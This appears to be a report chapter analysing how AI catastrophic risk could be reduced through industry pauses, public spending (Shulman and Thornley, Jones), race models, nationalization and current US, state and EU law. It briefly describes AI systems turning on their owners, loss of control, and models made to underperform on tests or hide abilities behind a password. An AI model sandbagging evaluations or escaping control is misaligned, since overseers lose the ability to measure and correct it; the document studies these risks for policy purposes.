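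Members of a coalition don't have to pause at the same time to delay the frontier. If two equally advanced developers each stop for six weeks, one after the other, the frontier ends up six weeks behind where it would have been, just as if they had stopped together. If their pauses differ in length, the delay equals the shorter one. OpenAI's 25-day pause and Anthropic's six-week pause could therefore have delayed the frontier by 25 days if the two companies had been level, all their work had stopped and no other developer had been close.

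None of these conditions held exactly. OpenAI's pause mainly covered reinforcement learning, while Anthropic postponed pretraining. UA.News reports that smaller internal research at Anthropic continues and will make up for some of its delay. Google is also close enough to both companies to matter.

Converting months of delay into a change in risk also requires a guess about how much the extra time would reduce risk. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and twelve well-used months would remove a fifth of it, or 200 basis points. If each month removed the same amount, the four-month delay from A acting alone would remove about 67 basis points, and the twelve-month delay from A and B together would remove all 200. A 25-day delay would remove about 14. If companies spent the time improving their products, the same delays might remove almost nothing.

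### Obstacles to a joint slowdown

The first obstacle to an industry-wide slowdown is that not every company wants one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that it was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His argument is reasonable for accidents, because each company can reduce its own risk. It does not address a race, in which Meta's position would limit how long the others could slow down. If Meta were six months behind the leader and did not join a coalition of all the other US developers, the coalition could gain at most six months before Meta caught up, even if the nearest Chinese developer were twelve months behind.

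Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. UA.News observes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. Nvidia is not one of the leading model developers, so its refusal would not set the limit in the same way, but developers outside a coalition could use its chips to catch up. Both Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, which did not require them to change their minds about the pace.

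Antitrust law is another difficulty, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. An agreement to postpone better models might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The law may obstruct agreements about pace more than it obstructs shared safety standards, and agreements about pace are the most valuable part of his plan because they lengthen the delay.

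Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slower pace would also suit the developers commercially, because each more capable model costs much more than the last and slowing down could show investors a clearer path to profit. If he is right, companies would have a selfish reason to keep a promise to slow down, and competition authorities would have reason to ask whether safety was the real purpose.

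Finally, nobody can enforce the promises made so far. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a standard that suit it. Promises that depend on everyone else have a different weakness. Tech Trenches described Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did so as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival never would.

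A member that secretly carries on does as much damage as one that openly refuses. In the example with companies A, B and C, the coalition of A and B gains twelve months if B keeps its word and four if it cheats. If B has an even chance of cheating, the expected gain is eight months. A would also lose its lead if B cheated, and that risk may deter A from joining. Embedded evaluators could reduce this danger if they worked inside every member and could tell the other members what they found. But members would face no penalty for what the evaluators reported, and Amodei now argues that only legislation can ensure that every company complies.

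## The US government's budget: what public spending could buy

A government can pass laws that bind every company, as Amodei now wants. It can also spend far more money than any donor has. Two academic studies calculate how much the United States should spend on preventing catastrophes.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether the package is worth the money, counting only the benefits to Americans. US agencies have had to apply cost-benefit analysis to major regulations since the Reagan administration.

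The analysis needs a price for preventing a death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Agencies estimate it by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or by observing how much extra people earn in dangerous jobs and what they pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley start with the low end of that range.

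A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. Lowering the risk of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. For 330 million Americans that gives

*0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 expected deaths prevented*

*181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion*

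*$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.*

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid everything at the start and the benefit came only at the end. The rate and the timing are both deliberately unfavorable to the package. The package costs about $1,200 per American over the decade and brings a discounted benefit of nearly $2,000 per American. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

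Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect. They say this estimate raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5, and above 20 with the main value of life and a 3% discount rate. The table gives the ratios for all four combinations.

| Reduction in risk | Value of a life and discount rate | Discounted benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million, 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
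| 0.1 points | $11.8 million, 3% | $1.6 trillion | $4 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million, 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million, 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

The first row is the only close one, and its benefit would fall below its cost if the government valued lives as low as some medical economists do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1 points are worth $412 billion, just above the cost. At the older benchmark of $50,000, which nobody has updated for inflation since the mid-1990s, they would be worth about half that, less than the cost.

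### One world in a thousand

The estimate of 0.1 percentage points comes from a thought experiment. Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 and differ only in what we are unsure about, with each possibility as common as the evidence warrants. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call that a low bar, but admit that a full defense would need more detail than their chapter can include.

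Preventing a catastrophe in 1 of 1,000 worlds is the same as reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points. Readers may find the claim easier to judge by counting worlds, but doing so adds no evidence. "One in a thousand" also sounds modest partly because it leaves out how many of the worlds are in danger to begin with.

Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk of catastrophe at 1.85% per decade. They combine Ord's figures for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total of at least 17%, and spread it evenly across the decades. To lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the $400 billion package would have to prevent about one catastrophe in 18, which seems achievable for that money. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would require it to prevent more than one in four. That is a much bolder claim, and they support it only with their own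 judgment. If Ord's figures are ten times too high, even a reduction of 0.1 points would mean preventing more than half of all catastrophes.

The package could reduce the risk by somewhat less than 0.1 percentage points and still be worth its cost. On the least favorable assumptions, it breaks even at 0.062 points, which means preventing a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. With the main value of life and the 3% discount rate, it needs only 0.025 points, or one world in 4,000. But any worlds in which the package causes a catastrophe must be subtracted from those in which it prevents one. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how many there are, though they mention that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

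### AI's part of the package

Very little of the money would go to AI. The cost estimate adds up as follows:

- $176.4 billion for biosecurity, doubling a five-year request in the Biden administration's 2023 budget
- $122.4 billion for a national system that monitors rivers and wastewater for new pathogens
- $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention
- up to $10 billion to reduce the risk of nuclear war
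- up to $10 billion for AI safety research and AI governance.

The total is $319.6 billion, of which pandemics account for 94% and AI for 3%. Shulman and Thornley round the total up generously to $400 billion.

The pandemic measures also have the strongest evidence behind them. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. So these measures, which make up most of the package, could pay for themselves even if no pandemic ever killed billions. There is no comparable record of AI disasters to support the same argument for AI measures.

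Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk they expect from the AI spending. AI's share would be 0.3 basis points if it were proportional to cost, and 5.6 if it were proportional to Ord's risk estimates. If the total reduction were 0.5 percentage points, the second method would give 28 basis points. The superforecasters of 2022 would have to reject that figure, because their estimates, spread evenly over the years to 2100, put the AI risk per decade at about 5 basis points for extinction and 27 for the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

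The AI money needs to achieve far less than this to be worth spending. If reducing the risk by ten basis points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the risk by 0.15 basis points over the decade, which is about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even a superforecaster who puts the decade's risk at 5 basis points could support that spending if the research removed at least 3% of the risk. Someone who thinks safety research mostly helps companies build stronger models faster would object to a budget of any size.

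### Price per basis point

If the $400 billion package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs $40 billion per basis point. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, it costs $8 billion per basis point. Zhang's comfortable bar for donors was $100 million per basis point, so government spending looks 80 to 400 times less cost-effective, but there are several reasons not to compare the figures directly.

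One reason is that $40 billion is an average over the whole package, while a donor's cost-effectiveness threshold applies to the next grant. The average and marginal costs can differ widely because each measure can leave less risk for the others to remove. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which safer laboratory research halves the chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and monitoring halves the chance that a spreading pathogen ends in existential catastrophe. If the initial risk is 1%, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point, so it costs twice as much per basis point as it would have if it had come first.

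The catastrophes also differ. Zhang's basis points measure existential risk, and humanity would probably recover from many events that kill 5 billion people. Ord puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the existential risk from it at 0.1%, so by his figures, cutting the risk of nuclear war by 50 basis points would cut existential risk by only one. Shulman and Thornley also use a different time span, counting only catastrophes in the next ten years.

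Finally, they chose the $400 billion as an upper limit on the cost and the 0.1 points as a lower limit on the effect, so $40 billion per basis point is the highest price consistent with their claims. The United States should be willing to pay even more, at least $65 billion per basis point on their least favorable assumptions and about $160 billion with the main value of life and the 3% discount rate. A government can rationally pay hundreds of times more than a donor because it is spending its citizens' money on their own safety, while a donor with a fixed budget has to look for the cheapest reduction in risk available anywhere.

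### Measures too expensive for one country

Some measures cost more than the United States alone would gain from them, but less than a group of countries would gain together. Shulman and Thornley's example would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. If the United States paid for it alone, it would receive $646 billion in benefits, for a net loss of $354 billion. If a group of countries with the same total population and the same value of life shared the cost, the combined benefit would be about $1.3 trillion, and both the United States and the group could come out ahead.

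Poorer countries have less to spend on safety, but they have many more people. About 8 billion people live outside the United States, and the same measure would prevent about 4.4 million expected deaths among them. With the same discounting, those countries would need to value each death prevented at only about $160,000 to cover the missing $354 billion.

They would also have to agree on who pays. Every country gets the reduction in risk whether or not it contributes, so each does best if the others bear the cost. The example depends on the cautious assumptions. With the main value of life and a 3% discount rate, a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $1.6 trillion to the United States, so it should pay the $1 trillion alone if nobody else will.

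### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone and arrives at far larger sums. He starts with the US response to COVID-19, when people cut back their economic activity at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense.

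Jones gives the comparison little weight. The pandemic was short, and he sees little evidence that 4% was the right amount. An earlier study he worked on found that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic. People also already knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows of an equally reliable way to spend money on protection from AI.

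Jones's figure of 5% of GDP comes from a calculation based on the value of a life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. This is the value of removing the entire risk, so spending that removed half of it would be worth at most 3% of GDP a year, and spending that removed a tenth would be worth at most 0.6%. Jones therefore writes that 5% "could be justified, depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

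He then builds a model in which a typical American divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a dangerous period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. Safety spending lowers the probability, with diminishing returns:

*remaining risk = starting risk × [1 − f + f × (1 − e)ⁿ]*

Here *f* is the share of the risk that money can remove, *e* is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove, and *n* is the total spent, in years of GDP. In the baseline case, the starting risk is 1%, and *f* and *e* are both one half. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75%, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount lowers it below 0.5%. The person cares only about their own life.

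With these values, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lower value → spending, % of GDP a year | Higher value → spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk (baseline 1%) | 0.5% → 8.3 | 2% → 23.2 |
| Removable share *f* (50%) | 20% → 5.9 | 80% → 20.8 |
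| Effectiveness *e* (50%) | 20% → 7.2 | 80% → 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million → 8.3 | $15 million → 20.2 |
| Length of the dangerous period (10 years) | 5 years → 16.9 | 20 years → 10.2 |

Adding a future generation as large as the present population raises the best amount to 29.5%. Halving the starting risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because these two numbers and the removable share affect the best amount only through their product. The best amount falls if money is less effective, and also if it is more effective, because less of it is then enough.

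Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, drawing the starting risk from between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best amount was zero in only 13% of the runs. Jones wrote in his January draft that investing at least 1% of GDP was optimal in most scenarios, but in the published chapter he claims only that such spending "can be justified".

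Even the weaker claim needs caution, because the baseline result is inconsistent with the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, but Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at about 0.6 years of GDP. The recommended spending is therefore more than twice what complete success would be worth. The March 2025 version seems to count ten years of safety spending when calculating the benefit but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

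With this error corrected, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety at the baseline values, so the best amount to spend is zero. It stays at zero unless spending a year's GDP would eliminate roughly 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%. The other results fall too. The original 15.8% would be right if the starting risk were 10%, because a tenfold increase in risk exactly offsets the correction. The median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was also 10%, and the earlier survey that Jones cites had a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the 2024 answers cover extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time, while the model's starting risk is the risk of extinction within ten years.

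The most important input is how much spending reduces the risk, and Jones has no data on it. His baseline assumes that spending a year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers the risk by 25 basis points, or $1.1 trillion per basis point. Shulman and Thornley's highest figure is $40 billion per basis point. If their figure is closer to the truth, a smaller program is clearly worth its cost, even if spending a large share of GDP is not.

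### What the government spends

Public spending on AI safety is tiny compared with any of these amounts. The main US agency for testing advanced models is a small center in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes part of a government technology loan.

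Congress also set aside at least $55 million in 2026 for AI research and measurement at NIST, the center's parent institute, according to the agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, though only part of such work concerns catastrophes. Nobody appears to have published a total for all agencies. Private donors now spend far more than the center. Manifund's entries for 2026 total 185 times the center's appropriation and nearly twice the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package allots to AI. They assumed the world spent less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI, so $1 billion of public money would probably achieve less today than they expected.

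Several proposals would give the center a larger budget. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, although he believes the center needs closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on such a center as the United Kingdom does, it would spend $850 million.

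By Shulman and Thornley's method, these budgets would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly to be worth their cost. The table takes US GDP as $28 trillion and uses their least favorable assumptions, under which reducing the risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion to Americans.

| Annual spending | Amount | Reduction in the probability of a global catastrophe that would justify one year's spending |
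|---|---|---|
| The center's 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 1 in 65 million |
| The center, fully funded by IFP's estimate | $84 million | 1 in 7.7 million |
| The center, at the UK's share of the budget | $850 million | 1 in 760,000 |
| AI's part of Shulman and Thornley's package | $1 billion | 1 in 650,000 |
| Their whole package | $40 billion | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1% of GDP | $280 billion | 1 in 2,300 |
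| 5% of GDP | $1.4 trillion | 1 in 460 |

To justify its cost, spending 5% of GDP for ten years would have to lower the risk by 2.2 percentage points, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the decade's total risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Spending 1% would have to lower it by 0.43 points, or about 40% of the decade's AI risk by Ord's figures. Fully funding the center for the decade would have to lower it by only about 0.0001 points. People who disagree widely about AI risk could therefore agree to increase the center's budget eightfold, but few of them could defend spending 5% of GDP.

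The government spends heavily on AI for other purposes. The administration's defense request for 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports a separate $5 billion pledge for science. If such spending speeds up AI development, it could easily change the risk more than a center with a budget thousands of times smaller.

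More money would not solve all of the center's problems. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to findings being altered or muted, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Even with a larger budget, the center's testing would do little to reduce the risk unless its findings reached a company or official willing to delay a dangerous model.

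## The United States acting alone: race, regulate or nationalize

The federal government can urge American AI companies to go faster, pass laws that slow them down, or take over their work. So far it has mostly urged them on. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares this approach to the space race, with one finish line and one victor, and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance.

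The effect of the government's choice on the probability of catastrophe depends partly on how much a race makes developers cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

### A model of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

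Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to *µ*, so a higher *µ* makes capability matter more compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if *µ* is 10 but often does if it is 0.5.

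The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε ÷ µ*, and winning is worth *s × e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε ÷ n*. The gain and the cost are equal when *s = µ ÷ (e × n)*, so

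*probability of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)*

as long as *µ* is smaller than *e × n*. If it is larger, all teams take full precautions and the probability is zero.

In the second case each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks. Writing *k* for *e × (n − 1) + 1*,

*probability of disaster = 1 − n × µ ÷ [(n + 1) × k] if µ < k, and otherwise kⁿ ÷ [(n + 1) × µⁿ].*

In the third case every team knows every capability. The strongest team always wins, and it gives up just enough safety to make the runner-up's challenge not worthwhile. If it leads by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ ÷ e*, or 1 if that is lower. The result is

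*probability of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ [e × (n + 1)] if µ < e,*

and otherwise the same expression plus *(µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [e × (n + 1) × µⁿ]*. The paper shows its results as curves. The table gives some values calculated from the formulas.

| *µ* | Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
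| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams never increases the risk of disaster, and teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a disaster requires a weak winner, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

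A government that merged its companies into one project would reduce the number of teams, but it might also alarm its rival. Suppose a merger reduces five teams to two and doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1. If *µ* is 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability, the model's probability of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. If *µ* is 4 and each team knows its own capability, the probability rises from 4% to 8%. Nobody has measured *µ* or enmity for the real race, so these percentages are not forecasts and we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

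Armstrong and colleagues list some of their simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams and exact knowledge of capabilities, but other assumptions matter more for the United States. In their model, any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower speed, so a team without rivals would face no risk. Teams also judge their own risk correctly, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect the developers who most underestimate the danger to be most likely to deploy. Each team's capability is drawn independently, so one team slowing down can't slow another. The model also has no government. In the forum discussion *AI arms race*, one suggestion was to add a regulator, and a commenter pointed out that teams may need some safety for their systems to work well in the real world.

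### Four strategies and how they fail

Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, think that making advanced AI safe may take decades of research. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore does not assume that slowing down a little is enough. They describe four ways governments might respond and rate the risks of each. The ratings are their own judgments and do not include probabilities.

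| Strategy | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |
| Off switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |

Under a light touch, which is roughly the present situation, private companies develop AI and the government mostly leaves them alone. Barnett and Scher expect the companies to race one another, foreign states to steal their models, and powerful models to reach terrorists. They doubt that defensive technology will keep up, as some people hope, because biological weapons, for example, are much easier to make than to defend against, and threats of retaliation don't deter suicidal attackers. They also think the arrangement can't last, since governments will step in once AI affects the balance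 of power.

In a national project, the US government takes control of AI development and races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than human experts in every field. It then uses its advantage to stop rival projects.

The United States and China could each deter the other from taking an AI project too far by threatening to sabotage it, for instance by corrupting its training data or destroying its data centers. This works only if each side can detect a dangerous project and stop it before it succeeds. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let the other country spy. Each side would also learn to block the methods already used against it, so sabotage might become harder over time. And both countries could still build an AI they can't control, simply because it was profitable.

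Barnett and Scher prefer the fourth strategy, a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work until researchers have good reason to believe it is safe to continue. Because a halt lacks political support, they first ask for an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt later. Their main argument is that noticing and solving safety problems requires moving slowly, and that a race leaves time only for the easiest ones. They also reject the compromise of banning only AI with harmful goals, because researchers can't yet reliably tell such systems from safe ones.

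The ratings favor the halt in one respect, because its low rating for risk of losing control seems to assume that countries have agreed to it and kept it. The difficulty of achieving this appears only in a list of drawbacks, while the national project's high risk ratings include the many ways it could go wrong. A fair comparison would multiply each strategy's benefit by its chance of being carried out. Even so, the order of the ratings follows fairly directly from the belief that safety research needs years or decades. Someone who thinks a few months is enough would rate the national project much better.

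### Nationalizing AI development

A national project could end the race between American companies and put one authority in charge of safeguards. It would also have to avoid seven kinds of failure identified by Barnett and Scher:

- losing the lead to China
- letting dangerous capabilities spread
- provoking a war
- running into limits of hardware or software
- building an AI with the wrong goals
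- failing to turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage
- misusing the resulting power at home, or being unable to use it.

If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all. At 80% each, that chance would fall to 21%. Not every failure would be catastrophic, though. For example, if AI progress stalled for lack of chips, the project would miss its goal without harming anyone.

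The president may already have the power to start such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government claimed most of the computing power needed for the largest training runs, it could in effect ban them outside its own project without formally taking over any company. Whether it could do this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

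Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether nationalizing would be wise, but warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than the current arrangement. She proposes safeguards including a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

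She also wants warnings to reach leaders quickly, and cites a system for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But faster warnings help only if leaders are willing to stop. The leaders of a project founded to beat China would have a strong reason to explain warnings away, so she wants them to keep the option of abandoning the race.

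Centralizing development would make it easier to halt if the government chose to, since there would be fewer developers to coordinate. Whether a centralized project is safer or more dangerous than competing companies could therefore depend on who is president.

### Whether to slow down first

The government could also regulate American companies before China agrees to do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario AI 2027, favors regulating first. In a summary of their July interview with him, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he thinks Chinese progress largely draws on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. The policies he supports include limits on research computing. For example, a company might have to use 80% of its computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

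He also argues that a country has more reason to restrain itself over AI than over nuclear weapons. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their owner, which a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to do. Superintelligence might also allow a president to become a dictator at home, and a president could hardly use nuclear weapons for that.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that democracies must lead in AI because otherwise authoritarian regimes will shape the rules and use the best models for repression on a massive scale. It therefore wants the United States to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The two sides disagree partly about which harm to prevent. A government using obedient AI to repress people would be terrible, but it wouldn't be an AI catastrophe, because people would still control the AI. It could still be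 an existential catastrophe if the repression became permanent.

The race model can show why it matters whether Chinese progress depends on American progress. In an example with invented numbers, the United States and China know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the United States leads by 0.3. The United States therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40%. If a law then requires American developers to raise their safety level to 0.8, China can win the race with a safety level just under 0.5. China prefers this because its own win is worth almost 0.5 to it, while an American win is worth only 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). The probability of disaster rises to about 50%.

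But suppose slower American progress also reduces China's capability by 0.15. China could then win only with a safety level below 0.35, and it would rather let the United States win than do that. Under this assumption, the law cuts the probability of disaster to 20%. Kokotajlo and his opponents could therefore disagree only about how the two countries' capabilities are linked in the model and still draw opposite conclusions about the law.

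Evidence on the gap between American and Chinese models partly supports both positions. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones and describes a clear American lead in areas from mathematics to long tasks that AI agents carry out alone. His estimate fits Amodei's range and ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. ChinaTalk's view that the gap would be about twice as long without copying is the most direct support for Kokotajlo.

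But if the United States stopped, China would continue its own research. Even on the most favorable reading, the United States would gain only about seven months from China having no new American work to copy.

All these estimates of the gap could also be wrong. Developers can deliberately make models underperform on tests or lock their full abilities behind a password, and a secret project would not be tested at all.

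If twelve well-used months would remove 200 basis points of risk, as in the earlier coalition example, a US pause of six to seven months would remove roughly 100 to 117. Ending copying would allow seven more months, which would remove at most another 117. But if using up the lead made a Chinese developer 30 percentage points more likely to build the system that decides the outcome, and that system would be 4 percentage points riskier than an American one, the pause would also add 120 basis points of risk. That would cancel the benefit of the shorter pause but only about half that of the longer one.

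No one knows whether Chinese systems would be riskier or how hard China would try to overtake the United States. Chan says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all mental work) but want to use AI throughout industry and public services. If so, a US slowdown would be less likely to let China build it first. But Chinese companies may have more ambitious aims than their government, and the government's aims could change. Barnett and Scher warn that a US national project might push China into an arms race.

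They agree with Kokotajlo that the United States could pause first if its lead is large enough. The pause would allow time for negotiation and, because it requires a sacrifice, would show China that the United States takes the danger seriously. If the lead is small, they think China has to be included from the start. In either case, Kokotajlo thinks a pause by the United States alone would be too short for the safety research. He expects the research to take more than a year, though he isn't certain of that, and is not sure that even a decade would be enough.

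His plan also calls for AI companies to publish essentially all their research, so that outsiders can check their safety practices and other countries can catch up. If the United States adopted this measure alone, its lead could shrink. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee who likes the idea, concedes that the United States would lose a huge part of its lead over China. Limiting computing power for research makes more sense as a first step, because it slows American companies without giving their methods away.

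### What current law can compel

Existing US laws do much less than any of these strategies would. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. It never required companies to run particular tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

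California has gone further than the federal government. The main duties in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The act does not let California stop a company from training or releasing a model.

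New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has similar disclosure duties, a shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours, and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has its own frontier AI act. Congress could override all three, and no state can bind a Chinese developer that does no business there.

The European Union has the strongest direct power over models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. If a provider breaks the rules or a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an American company could withdraw its model from Europe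 and keep developing it at home, so the EU's influence depends on how much the company wants European customers.

There seem to be no published estimates of how much these laws change the probability of catastrophe. The American state laws could lower it mainly by making companies keep their own promises. In the earlier example with five developers, a safety rule that all of them followed would lower the probability by 100 basis points. If a disclosure law made it 5 percentage points more likely that they all followed the rule, the law would lower the probability by 5 basis points. That would be more than most of the donors' estimates imply for a $100 million grant. But the 5 percentage points are a guess, and a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

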